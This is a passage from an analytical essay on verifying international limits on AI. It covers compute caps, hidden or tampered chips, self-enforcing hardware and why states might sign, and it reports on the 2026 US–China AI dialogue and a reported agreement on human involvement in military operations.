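| Cap on total data-centre computing | Weakens in the same way | Fails if the hidden stock is large |
| Caps on tested capability | Holds if the tests are reliable | Fails, because nobody tests the model |
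| Sharing the leading models | Holds for models that states declare | Fails unless the state admits it has the model |
| Mutual veto | Weakens, because small projects can escape it | Fails, because no rival can disable the chips |
| One joint project for the most advanced AI | Weakens, because rival projects are easier to hide | Fails if the hidden project keeps up |
| Limits on military forces | Mostly holds | Mostly holds |

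*The guarantees are those of Aarne and Petrie. The entries on how each would fare are rough judgements.*

Limits on ships and large weapons, the oldest kind of arms control, best withstand changes in the cost or survivability of military AI, because satellites can count this equipment however a state trained its AI. Aarne and Petrie warn that such limits would miss gains that need no new equipment, such as better strategy or cyberattacks.

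### Cheaper training and hidden chips

Suppose states cap each training run at 10²⁷ operations, and better methods make training three times as efficient every year. After five years, a run within the cap can achieve what originally took 243 times as much computing. Updating the cap every three months could keep up, since efficiency would improve by only about a third between updates. It would not keep up with a sudden hundredfold gain. Changing the rules would also require the consent of all or most member states, and a state that benefited from the loose cap might refuse.

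Aarne and Petrie reply that better methods help large projects as well as small ones, so those with the most computing will stay ahead and can use their models for defence. They therefore think it is enough to govern whichever AI is most advanced at the time. This is a good answer to the fear of terrorists with a few chips, but it does not solve the problem of capability thresholds. Once a model that can find a rival's missile launchers can be built under the cap, the launchers remain exposed even if others have better models.

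A cap on computing can also make a secret discovery of more efficient methods more valuable. The cap prevents a rival whose methods are ten times less efficient from compensating by using ten times as much computing.

Chips outside the scheme could be older ones, consumer graphics cards or new ones from a secret factory. Aarne and Petrie would begin with a census of existing chips, which a fairly small number of companies own, and recall some of them to add the protection. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would look for the rest. The authors accept that some chips would escape the count but expect the number to be small. How small it has to be depends on how efficient training is:

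| Hidden processors | Time at present efficiency | If training needs a tenth of the computing | If it needs a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |

*Time to match a training run of 10²⁷ operations, if each processor does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run is invented.*

If an agreement limited the number of AI processors each country could own, and inspectors missed 10,000 of them, the error would hardly matter at first. But if training became a hundred times more efficient, those processors could do work that once took a million, and the same error would become a serious breach. Inspections would have to become stricter as training needed fewer processors, even if no more were hidden.

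States could also tamper with protected chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors examine about one finished device in every 1,000. If 1,000 devices were compromised, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one, and if 10,000 were, they would almost certainly catch one. But a single compromised device would have a 99.9 percent chance of going undetected, and one may be enough to smuggle out a finished model. The scheme would therefore be better at preventing large secret training projects than at keeping a model from leaking.

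The chips have one advantage over the ABM Treaty's six months' notice if they enforce the rules themselves. A state that wants to leave must then first manufacture new chips without the enforcement mechanism. Its rivals can watch it do so, and it cannot shorten their warning by giving formal notice. They lose this warning if the state already has enough chips without the mechanism in storage. Chips that only report what they are doing lack this advantage, because a state can stop reporting and use all of them freely the same day.

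### Why a leading state might sign

A state whose technological lead is growing has an obvious reason to refuse most balance-of-power guarantees. Aarne and Petrie concede that these would require it to give up a very large advantage, either by not developing the technology or by sharing it. They expect a leader to offer a narrower promise that its AI work will not threaten other states' security, for instance by undermining their nuclear deterrents. Such a promise is hard to verify, because a new way of finding submarines could come from almost any field of research. It also favors the leader, because the lagging state might have little bargaining power left by the time an unforeseen danger appeared.

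The objection is weaker if nobody knows who will lead. Suppose the winner of a race would get 0.8 of a prize and the loser 0.2, and accidents and hostility would destroy a tenth of each share. An agreement would give each side half. If q is a state's estimate of its own chance of winning, the expected value of racing is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.6q), which is less than the 0.5 from an agreement when q is below about 59 percent. Both states would therefore sign if they agreed that the odds were fairly even, but neither would sign if each put its own chance at 60 percent.

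Even a clear favourite could gain from an unequal agreement. A state with a 90 percent chance of winning the race would value it at about 0.67 and its rival would value it at 0.23, so both would prefer a division of 0.7 to 0.3. Once the favourite has become the certain winner, however, it can get 0.72 by racing, so it has a reason to break the agreement. This is the commitment problem again. Chips that enforce the rules would help by slowing its exit from the agreement.

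The Washington treaty gives the reply some support. In 1921 the United States accepted naval equality with Britain even though it had the money to build the world's largest navy. But Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships, so an American lead was much less certain than the country's wealth suggested.

American officials sounded more confident about AI in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was probably many years behind in chips and that American companies had to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The United States had just tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. A government that believes it is far ahead has little reason to accept equal limits, though it might reconsider after an unpleasant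 surprise.

### The US–China AI dialogue

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI but have not agreed to limit it. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that they held the first round of a dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations. After President Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced that the dialogue would continue in November and that they would create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, but the American one uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, instead of "AI".

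The arrangement includes no verification or enforcement and does not change the balance of AI power. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* therefore classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to reduce the risk of accidental escalation, rather than as arms control. Because the arrangement does not depend on a calculation about forces, no technical breakthrough can make it obsolete. The incident channel could be useful if an AI system attacked a command network and the victim had minutes to decide whether the other government had ordered the attack. But it would only help if the other government answered, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

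Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This goes further than the 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included the new agreement. Neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reported that when a reporter asked Trump what minimal safeguards for AI would mean, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

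Before the trip, Bessent had said he expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two governments scheduled the next round for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), and were still preparing it through their trade negotiators.
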